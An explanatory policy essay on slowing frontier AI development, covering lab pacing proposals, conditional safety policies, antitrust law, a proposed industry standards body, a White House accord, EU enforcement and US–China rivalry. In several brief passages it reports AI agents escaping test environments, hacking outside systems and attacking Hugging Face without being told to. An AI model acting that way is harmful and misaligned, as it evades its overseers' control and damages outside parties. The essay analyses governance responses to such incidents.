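The essay's plan has three steps. First, frontier developers give embedded evaluators continuing, employee-like access. Second, companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. But outside evaluators do not by themselves slow a company down, and the second and third steps, which would, depend on others.

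According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Amodei published at 10 a.m. Eastern time that Saturday. An hour later Elon Musk, whose SpaceX owns the developer SpaceXAI, wrote that "Dario is right". At 12:30 p.m. Altman agreed that developers needed to pace their work on frontier AI. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

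These statements were easy to make. A company that intended to race would also want its rivals to pace themselves, so it had the same reason to applaud. Altman gave better evidence that day when he also announced that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. That delays a very large payday, although a company with commercial reasons to wait could have given the same explanation.

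Altman had also told his staff that week that OpenAI might slow down its most advanced work, possibly together with other labs. Oreskovic, citing a Bloomberg report, says Altman was unsure whether all the other labs would agree. His remarks fit a stag hunt, in which each player gains by cooperating only if the others do too.

### Why 2026 and not 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. None of the leading developers paused, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company a few months later.

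Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what they would do with it. Models then could not act coherently in the world, and they were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models, however, misbehave in ways that researchers can study. Amodei believes that delaying critical levels of AI capability by a year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent the extra time on alignment.

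This is a good argument for doing alignment research on capable models, but a weaker one against having slowed down in 2023, because the time would have had other uses too. Amodei himself says that society needs longer to deliberate about AI, and that was also true in 2023. Anthropic (2026) complained in February that government action on safety had been slow despite three years of rapid progress in AI. But legislators might well have wasted a six-month pause. According to Berkowitz, they had only just realised in September 2026 that cracking down could benefit them politically.

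Waiting also raised the price of slowing down. By the time the models were worth studying, the companies had share sales to protect.

### The race to the top

Amodei's case for competing at all rests on a "race to the top", in which a company shows that a responsible practice is possible and market pressure then pushes its rivals to copy it. Amodei (2026) explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the term does not mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

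Amodei's main example is hiring. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done this, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

There is some evidence that one company's safety measures can lead others to adopt similar ones. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and by its account, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months. Governments were also pressing companies for safety policies at the time, so Anthropic's example may not be the only reason. California, New York and the European Union have since begun requiring developers to publish such frameworks. A clearer case of one company following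 another came in September 2026, when Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would have them too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

However, the practices that spread were affordable. Anthropic says it could install its current safeguards, such as filters that block help with biological weapons, at a reasonable cost. It doubts that any company acting alone could meet the requirements for much more capable models. For example, it cites a RAND report, which found that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies.

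Amodei admits that leading the field gives a company more influence over the others but also speeds everyone up. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals to race to superintelligence as well as to the top. He considers this a bad trade because he finds Anthropic's idea of the top woefully inadequate. He also notes Amodei's concession that the race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. If so, a company could keep some of the influence while doing less to speed up everyone else.

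Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes has, but says that at other times it has not. Neither measures how much the lead has improved safety or accelerated AI development, and the strategy is worthwhile only if the safety benefit outweighs the acceleration.

Amodei's plan for pacing AI development asks for coordination and government support, which shows where the race to the top stops working. If pacing could spread by example, Anthropic could slow down first and wait for the other companies to copy it.

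### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of causing a catastrophe unless its safeguards would keep the risk below acceptable levels. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to keep that promise regardless of what others did. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reported.

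Anthropic's old promise was less binding than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account by someone who takes significant responsibility for the change, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Anthropic warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The author concedes that people could easily have thought the promise was binding, and that this was Anthropic's fault.

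The current policy makes Anthropic's commitments depend on its position in the race:

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor will soon | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such a model, or close to one, have strong safeguards | Match or exceed their overall risk reduction, with delays if necessary |
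| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | Nothing specific, though Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing |

The last row covers the case that matters most in a race, and there Anthropic does not bind itself. In the first row, a delay can last only as long as Anthropic's lead, much as the leader's caution in the 2013 model depended on its margin. In the second, one careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic from the commitment.

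The trigger is also high. A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if automated research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a constant or slowing pace would not count, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools. Amodei could therefore announce in September that recursive self-improvement had started without triggering any of these commitments. The July version was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December.

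OpenAI and Google DeepMind included similar escape clauses in their 2025 frameworks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first conclude that this would not meaningfully add to the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework says that the company's adoption of its protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Each clause is reasonable for the company that wrote it, but together they mean that one careless release could lower standards at several companies. OpenAI's requirement to keep stronger safeguards than the rival somewhat limits how far its standards could fall.

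### Going first

Late on 12 September, David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace their development without waiting for the government. According to Berkowitz, Sacks said that if they did not, the proposal was either an election-season trick or "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that suit the companies being regulated.

Sacks had spent the day publicising the argument that a slowdown lets adversaries catch up, so he was daring the companies to do something he apparently thought was harmful. The dare is also an unfair test of a company in a prisoner's dilemma, which can sincerely want a joint slowdown and still refuse to go first. But Altman had weakened that excuse by saying that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety.

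The companies' conduct since then partly answers Sacks. Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators, and the White House accord later encouraged other companies to take similar steps. In October, Anthropic scheduled a policy framework on the pace of development for 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). It also kept releasing models, including Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later.

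On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic could lose sales through this unilateral restraint. But pausing releases does not necessarily slow development, because a company can stop selling new models while it continues to train them and use them for its own research. Its rivals would then find it harder to tell how far ahead it was.

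Karpf objects to letting the companies' leaders set the pace at all. He believes Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions, since Anthropic did not delay its own share sale. In his view, all the proposals benefit Anthropic, for instance by making its rivals adopt tests it already runs. He goes too far in saying that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, because the September essay called on governments to require embedded evaluators and the November one proposed legislation. But a law that follows Anthropic's outline could still suit Anthropic. Karpf would rather see regulators enforce rules aggressively and hold companies liable for the harm they cause, which would change companies' incentives without requiring them to trust one another.

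Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, doubts that the danger is real. In a podcast interview in January 2026, he complained that respected people had done a lot of damage by telling end-of-the-world stories that belonged in science fiction. If he is right, competition between the companies is not a coordination failure. Nvidia earns more when developers race, though AI companies can also gain from making their products sound all-powerful.

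The Hugging Face incident, six months after Huang spoke, is some evidence against him, because hundreds of agents attacked a real company without being told to. The extent of the danger beyond that is much less clear. Amodei worries that current trends could lead to a takeover of the internet, but a reader who expects those trends to slow has little reason to share that worry.

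## Agreements between companies, antitrust law and regulation

If competition keeps any one company from slowing down alone, several could agree to slow down together. In the United States, that agreement might violate antitrust law because the companies are direct competitors. They have looked for ways around this: an exemption from the law, their own standards body, a set of promises to the president, and legislation that would bind everyone.

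### Why a slowdown pact is risky

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or divide up customers, as illegal regardless of the justification. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against any benefit to it. Private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses, and the Justice Department can prosecute blatant cases as crimes.

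A price war is a coordination failure for the companies in it, and antitrust law exists largely to stop companies from solving such failures by agreement. A pact to slow AI development looks like the kind of agreement the law forbids, because companies that compete to offer better models would be agreeing to offer them later.

Shared safety tests carry much less antitrust risk than a promise not to train a more capable model before an agreed date, which restricts what the companies compete over. Suppose three developers adopt the same test for whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon. Each can still train and release what it likes, when it likes, and customers can compare the results. Incident reports are similar, since learning how a rival's model escaped its test environment doesn't restrict what anyone sells. A report that revealed a launch date or a planned price would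 be riskier.

The companies would presumably defend such a promise as a safety measure. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in 1978, in a case against the National Society of Professional Engineers, whose ethics code stopped members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous engineering. The Court held that a defendant cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. An AI company would be making much the same argument if it said that competition makes everyone cut corners.

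It could argue instead that a safer model is a better product, so its customers benefit. That argument would work for a model that is less likely to leak customers' data, but less well for one that is less likely to cause a catastrophe, because most of the people at risk from a catastrophe are not customers.

On 18 September 2026, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California over an alleged agreement to slow down. The four named plaintiffs, who want to represent paying subscribers nationwide, argue that the agreement will make subscriptions less valuable, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Their lead lawyer also warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between these companies control its safety, so people who fear AI may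 still oppose a pact.

The plaintiffs say most of the coordination happened on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay on pacing and the other companies' leaders endorsed it. They still have to prove an agreement. Competitors may lawfully watch and copy one another, and endorsing an essay is different from promising to hold back if others do. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Their position is prudent because courts generally protect lobbying, even when competitors do it together.

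Amodei had anticipated this problem and wanted the government to mediate talks between the companies or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption or a law to start work. The two positions are more compatible than they sound, because a company can take some safety measures without making an agreement with a rival. *Sam Altman* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI now writes "explicit safety cases" before training runs that it expects to increase capability significantly. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that OpenAI later disclosed that it had also paused training of its most capable models in September. But Amodei also wanted joint limits on the rate of progress, and a company would want legal protection before agreeing to those.

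### Exemption or guidance?

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts whether a safety slowdown needs special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). One useful tool is the business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan they have described. One expert asked for "prompt (!)" replies, and another wished for more confidence in today's agencies.

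A letter would still leave companies open to lawsuits from subscribers, because it only states what the Justice Department intends to do. Only Congress can reliably remove that risk, and the panel worried that Congress would write a bad exemption or one that the technology soon made obsolete. One member preferred to regulate the developers directly, which would avoid the problem because companies that obey a law are not conspiring.

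Officials have been suspicious of the companies' motives. The Trump administration called their request for a broad exemption "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department. He doubted the sincerity of companies that request both more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

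A company can consistently ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption. If it wants everyone to slow down, it may not mind whether a law or an agreement between companies brings that about. But a company that wants to keep newcomers out could make the same two requests, so they are weak evidence of motive. The scope of the requested exemption is better evidence, because permission to decide jointly when new models may be released is much easier to abuse than permission to discuss safety incidents.

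An American exemption would not protect companies from European competition law, which can apply to a pact between American companies if it affects European customers. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, observes that Europe "has nobody to ask" for a waiver. Since 2004, companies there have had to judge for themselves whether an agreement qualifies for an exemption, although the European Commission can offer informal guidance.

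### The Banks–Schiff bill

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, proposed an exemption before Amodei asked for one. Their bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), was introduced on 23 July. It would let companies share information about AI security risks, help one another deal with them, and agree to delay or limit the development, training, testing, release or use of AI. Before starting, they would have to notify the Justice Department in writing of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction, but they would not need its approval.

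Qualifying risks include theft by a hostile state, help with making weapons of mass destruction, disruption of critical infrastructure, and AI that people can no longer oversee or shut down. AI that improves itself also qualifies if the self-improvement creates a substantial risk of one of the others. The bill could therefore cover an agreement to slow recursive self-improvement.

The Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026) presents the bill mainly as a defence against distillation, in which a foreign lab trains its own model on an American model's answers. It describes the permitted agreements as limits on deployment and does not mention training, which matters more for pacing. Google and several AI safety groups endorsed the bill. Anthropic and OpenAI are not on the sponsors' list of endorsers.

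A company that relied on the exemption would have to prove that it acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing these risks, and no more than an insubstantial part of the agreement could serve any other purpose. Amodei argued in September that coordinated pacing would let developers do vital safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which a plaintiff could cite as evidence of a commercial purpose. The company could answer that keeping its advantage was a side effect and not the purpose, but it would have to prove this.

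Other parts of the text are less strict. It explicitly warns that the exemption does not permit price-fixing, dividing up markets or boycotts, but only in relation to information sharing. For agreements to delay, the exclusive-purpose test has to rule out such conduct. The notices to the Justice Department would also be exempt from public-records requests, so the public might never learn what the companies had agreed.

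The Attorney General could ask a court to block a pact that was likely to increase AI security risks overall. Those risks include China deploying AI in ways that threaten national security, so an administration that thinks slowing AI development helps China could argue for blocking a pact to slow down.

The bill would make a pact legal but would not require companies to keep it. Permission to talk might be enough in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma a company could gain an advantage by signing the pact and then breaking it, and the bill has no penalty for that.

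The bill has made little progress. wtfvote.us' *A bill to establish the applicability of antitrust laws* (2026) lists it with the Senate Judiciary Committee, and AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) records no House action beyond the introduction of a companion bill on the same day. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The bill builds on a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyber threats without antitrust liability. ArcaMax reports that political objections to the federal cybersecurity agency have helped delay a long-term renewal of even that law.

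### A regulator run by the industry

In July 2026 Hassabis proposed an American standards body for frontier AI based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, or FINRA. FINRA is a private organisation, funded by the brokerage industry, that regulates American brokers under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Companies would submit their models for testing up to thirty days before release, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. The testers would look for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first and later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States.

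*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), citing The Information, reports that the three companies hoped to launch a body with that tentative name by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but they planned to go ahead without it after a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

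The proposal leaves out the government, whose backing gives FINRA much of its power. American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, so a broker that FINRA expels is largely out of business. The SEC also reviews FINRA's rules and disciplinary decisions. By contrast, the Standards Authority would bind only the companies that chose to join, and nobody has set out what it could do to a member that broke its rules. If the worst penalty were expulsion, a company that wanted to race could leave.

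Giving the body stronger powers would bring back the antitrust problem. If three companies could keep a fourth company's model off the market, they could be accused of running a boycott. The Supreme Court ruled on an abuse of this kind in 1982. An executive at a company that made boiler safety devices also sat on the engineering society committee that interpreted the safety code. He helped arrange an official interpretation that his company used to persuade customers that a new competitor's device was unsafe. The competitor sued, and the Court held the society liable.

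Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, made a similar complaint in September, accusing the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that he accepted the need for guardrails but questioned who was writing them, who could take part and whom they would protect. Cohere competes with these labs, so Gomez has an interest in who writes the rules, but the boiler case shows that his worry is reasonable.

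Hassabis's practical reply is that testing frontier models takes scarce experts and a lot of computing power, and industry is the most likely source of money for both. The Council on Foreign Relations article suggests a way to accept the money without giving donors control. AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, but only neutral funders would pay for deciding what counts as safe. This would answer much of Gomez's objection if neutral funders are willing to pay.

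The article also warns that having companies pay for their own assessment would resemble the credit-rating arrangement that undermined public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA guards against this by having more public than industry representatives on its board. An AI regulator would also be a prime target for spies because it would have early access to every leading model. It could test only what companies let it see unless it had guaranteed access, and the systems it certified would keep changing after the test.

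Testing before release would also miss accidents inside the companies. The attack on Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was running its own tests, so a check on finished products might have come too late to prevent it.

### The White House accord

Six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, using the term that Trump now prefers to artificial intelligence. They were Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Amodei and Musk. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

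1. Internal controls to monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack or access other systems.
2. An internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board to receive reports from the other three and make sure that the company acts on them.

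The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. None of the four layers limits how fast anyone develops AI. The outside auditor reports to the company's own board, so rivals would learn little from the accord about whether the company was keeping its promises.

The accord imposes no legal duty or penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start". The text leaves open the possibility of making the measures law, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering this.

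The argument for self-policing is that companies need people to trust their products. Huang made this argument at the White House when he said that "safety is how trust is earned", and Zuckerberg also stressed public confidence. The need for trust gives companies a good reason to fix failures that customers can see, but less reason to fix problems inside the laboratory that customers can't.

Basu also notes that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings from inside the company. Months after those warnings, its models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, people inside OpenAI noticed the danger and their superiors did not listen. More internal monitoring would not solve that problem. An outside auditor reporting directly to the board might, because executives would find it harder to ignore, but the directors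 would still have to be willing to overrule the executives.

Trump's support does not protect the signatories from antitrust law. In 1940 the Supreme Court ruled against oil companies that had bought up surplus gasoline to support its price, and it rejected their defence that federal officials had known about the purchases and approved them. Meetings about auditing methods carry little risk, but if the signatories used them to agree on release dates, the president's signature would be a poor defence.

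The companies may also face legal consequences for broken promises. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it might act against one that advertised its four layers of control and never built them, even if the accord itself is only morally binding. A day after the signing, Raw Story's *Trump admin quietly opens broad probe after handshake 'self-regulation' deal* (2026) reported, citing an unnamed senior official, that the FTC had opened an investigation into safety practices at Anthropic and OpenAI.

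### Binding everyone by law

Amodei does not think voluntary measures are enough. In his November essay, he wrote that a single company's defection could "put the public at risk" even if most others behaved safely (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). He proposed five principles for legislation, which the table compares with the European Union's AI Act. The Act already places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

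| Amodei's principle | What a law would require | Nearest rule in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess each frontier model when training or internal use begins, and disclose serious incidents | Developers assess risks and report serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Government agencies, or testers they license, examine models and the government can block a release or a training run | Developers test their own models, and the European Commission can evaluate them and restrict their sale |
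| Embedded evaluators | Outside assessors get roughly employee-like access | None |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | Companies wait before using a much more capable model to improve later ones | None |
| Pacing the frontier | An agency holds back models that reach set levels of capability without matching safeguards | None |

The last two principles deal directly with the pace of development. In September, Amodei considered limiting the computing power that companies use for capability research. According to Parekh, Amodei now prefers thresholds for what models can do, because companies could then move faster by making their models safer. Parekh points out that such thresholds, combined with the power to block training runs, come close to a licence to train.

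Anthropic has adopted a version of the speed limit itself, waiting 14 days after training a model before letting it do research to improve the capabilities of later ones. If a company produced a new model every three months, the wait would lengthen each cycle by no more than about 15%, and by less if people carried on with other work in the meantime. Anthropic has also delayed training as well as releases, putting off training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment.

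Anthropic's legislative framework from June had given more detail on how regulation would work. Companies would have to report serious security incidents within 15 days and publish a risk report at least every six months, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*. They would also have to hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. A system for rating and assigning evaluators, which the White House accord lacks, would stop companies from choosing the most lenient one. Fines would depend on a company's global revenue and rise with repeated violations (Quartz, 2026).

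Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. The framework partly addresses this concern by exempting small start-ups, though it would still cover a company growing fast enough to threaten Anthropic. It would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of total computation, and only if the developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research.

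Congress has not passed any of this. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and have promised to make AI regulation a priority, but they would probably need a two-thirds majority in each to override a Trump veto. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Newsweek that enough Republican support was possible but unlikely. Shobita Parthasarathy, who studies public policy at the University of Michigan, was more hopeful that Republicans had seen the consequences of doing nothing.

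Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees the threat of a veto as a chance for lighter regulation. Such a law might require risk reports but would probably not let an agency stop a training run. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, writes that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. OpenAI published a proposal for shared capability limits on the same day as Amodei's essay, but did not specify a role for government or a means of enforcement.

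Congress has narrower bills to choose from. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) describes one from Senator Mark Warner that would set up testing before deployment and a voluntary system for reporting incidents. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he does not want compliance to shield companies from lawsuits. If Congress does not act, states could adopt much of his plan.

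The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission could now enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models by inspecting the models, restricting their access to the market and fining their developers. The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For example, a company with a turnover of $50 billion would face a maximum fine of $1.5 billion. In September, OpenAI was reportedly seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. If breaking the rules raised the value of a company that size by 1%, the gain would be about nine times the fine. Losing access to European customers would be a much stronger deterrent.

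The Commission may soon use these powers. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, after AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the AI Act doesn't cover such tests because it exempts research. If they are right, Europe can regulate the models that companies sell there but has much less power over models still in development.

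## Rivalry between states

Congress could order every American AI developer to slow down, but it has no authority over developers in China. Slowing development in both countries would require an agreement between two governments that distrust each other.

### The security dilemma

In 1950 the political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" for a trap that states can fall into without wanting war. One state strengthens its army to feel safer. Its neighbour can't be sure the army is only for defence, so it strengthens its own. The first state ends up no safer, and both have spent a lot of money.

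Robert Jervis used the stag hunt to explain this trap in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978). He argued that it is worse when attacking is easier than defending or when a rival can't tell weapons for attack from weapons for defence, and worst when both are true. A border fortress, for example, alarms the neighbours less than a column of tanks because the fortress can't move.

Defensive AI is hard to tell from offensive AI. A model that finds flaws in American software so that engineers can repair them can find flaws in Chinese software too. Satellite photographs of a data centre don't show whether its chips are being used to design medicines or plan cyberattacks. It is less clear whether attack has the advantage. An attacker needs only one flaw that the defender missed, but a defender with the better model can find its own flaws first. Being ahead helps in either case, so even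 a government with purely defensive aims has a reason to race.

The United States limits sales of advanced chips to China partly to keep them out of weapons. Chinese officials can see the limits as an attempt to hold back their whole economy, which gives China a reason to build its own chip industry. US officials can then see that effort as preparation for a conflict.

This explanation assumes that both governments would hold back if each were sure the other would too. If one state wants to dominate its rival, the rival's fear is justified, and reassuring the first state would only help it. The two cases look alike from outside because neither side cooperates, as in a failed stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma.

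### What three groups of experts concluded

In September 2025, Perry World House, an international affairs institute at the University of Pennsylvania, and the research organisation RAND published findings from papers they had commissioned on the race for artificial general intelligence (AGI). The six contributors included Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and James Fearon, a political scientist known for his work on why states go to war. The organisers collected competing arguments and did not try to produce a joint position.

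*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) presents conflicting views on when the danger is greatest. Some contributors fear the ambiguous period before AGI arrives, while others fear the speed of the race itself. They also disagree about whether AGI would upset the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive weapons within reach of more people. This second disagreement matters for diplomacy because the United States and China would have directly conflicting interests if AGI helped the United States find China's missile submarines, but they share an interest in keeping terrorists from acquiring a new plague.

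Some of the papers argue that traditional arms control is poorly suited to AGI. Two contributors, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, had earlier examined the general problem in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). When civilian and military uses of a technology are hard to tell apart, inspectors need extensive access to detect cheating, and that access also exposes many secrets. One alternative in the collection is an "AI cartel" that would separate military applications from civilian ones.

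The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank in Washington, held a roundtable in the US Capitol on 18 September 2025. Its partner, the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, paid for the event. About 80 people from government, national security, universities, industry and civil society, including two members of Congress, took part under the Chatham House Rule. They received background papers, heard expert panels and discussed what the government could usefully do without knowing when AGI would arrive. The organisers then wrote up the discussion and added their own policy options.

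According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), the panellists warned against assuming that the United States and China are racing toward the same goal. American companies talk about AGI, while China's "AI Plus" strategy concentrates on putting AI into factories, hospitals and other existing industries. Cheap, widely used models that are good enough might matter more than the best model. Several speakers also thought that companies were driving the race and governments were following. The speakers based their view of China on public information and acknowledged that they could see little of its internal debates.

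The panellists distinguished two ways AI could lead to conflict. States could escalate "over" AI, for example by cutting off a rival's chips or sabotaging its laboratories. They could also escalate "through" AI, if a military system misread a situation or a cyberattack went further than anyone intended. The participants were sceptical of a "Manhattan Project" for AGI, which a congressional commission had recommended in 2024. They thought the secrecy and central control of the original project would not work in an industry that is private, global and largely open. Beijing would also find it hard to interpret such a project as a precaution.

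The Canadian exercise was smaller. On 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, brought together about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives in Ottawa for a day. The participants read a background paper and worked through five scenarios for 2030. Cass-Beggs and da Mota built the scenarios in *AI National Security Scenarios* by varying how fast AI improves, how well people can control it and how many developers are near the frontier.

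| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Main danger | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI stall | About the current level, easier to control | Misuse | Promote adoption and strengthen cyber defences |
| Precarious precipice | Advanced but below AGI, mostly controllable | People gradually lose influence over decisions | Manage disruption and coordinate regulation |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more controllable superintelligences | Extremely fast, AI-driven war | Cooperate to avoid conflict |
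| Hyperpower | One controllable superintelligence | Global tyranny | Cooperate so that it serves everyone |
| Rogue superintelligence | One or more that nobody can control | Human extinction | Cooperate to prevent anyone from building it |

A government's view of the race depends heavily on which scenario it expects. A government that expects one controllable superintelligence has a strong reason to make sure it is the owner, while one that expects to lose control has nothing to gain from winning. The exercise did not estimate how likely each scenario was, so it can't show which government is right.

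Its recommendations, the most ambitious of the three, included arms-control agreements between the leading AI powers, limits on AI in key military decisions, and a ban on developing AGI anywhere until a legitimate process had judged the risk tolerable. It also recommended that, if the leading powers were unwilling, other countries prepare agreements that those powers could join later. The Federation of American Scientists instead suggested better testing, war games, a coordination office in Washington and closer work with allies, but no agreement with China.

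The hosts' positions may explain some of this. Canada can't win a race between the United States and China, so an agreement between the two is its best protection. People meeting in the US Capitol naturally consider what the US government can do by itself.

The groups also differ over who is racing. The Perry World House project starts from competition between the United States and China, while the Capitol panellists thought the pressure came mainly from companies. If the panellists were right, domestic law could remove much of that pressure without China's cooperation. But governments also have their own reasons to compete. In September 2026 Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

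### How long a lead lasts

If an American developer is three months ahead of a Chinese rival and halves its speed while the rival continues at full speed, the American developer will lose its lead in six months. In that time, it will make only three months' worth of progress at its old rate, while the rival will make six months' worth.

In general, a lead of L months lasts L/(1 − s) months if the leader slows to a fraction s of its old speed.

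| Leader's new speed | A 3-month lead lasts | A 6-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 3 months | 6 months |
| Half | 6 months | 12 months |
| Three-quarters | 12 months | 24 months |
| Nine-tenths | 30 months | 60 months |

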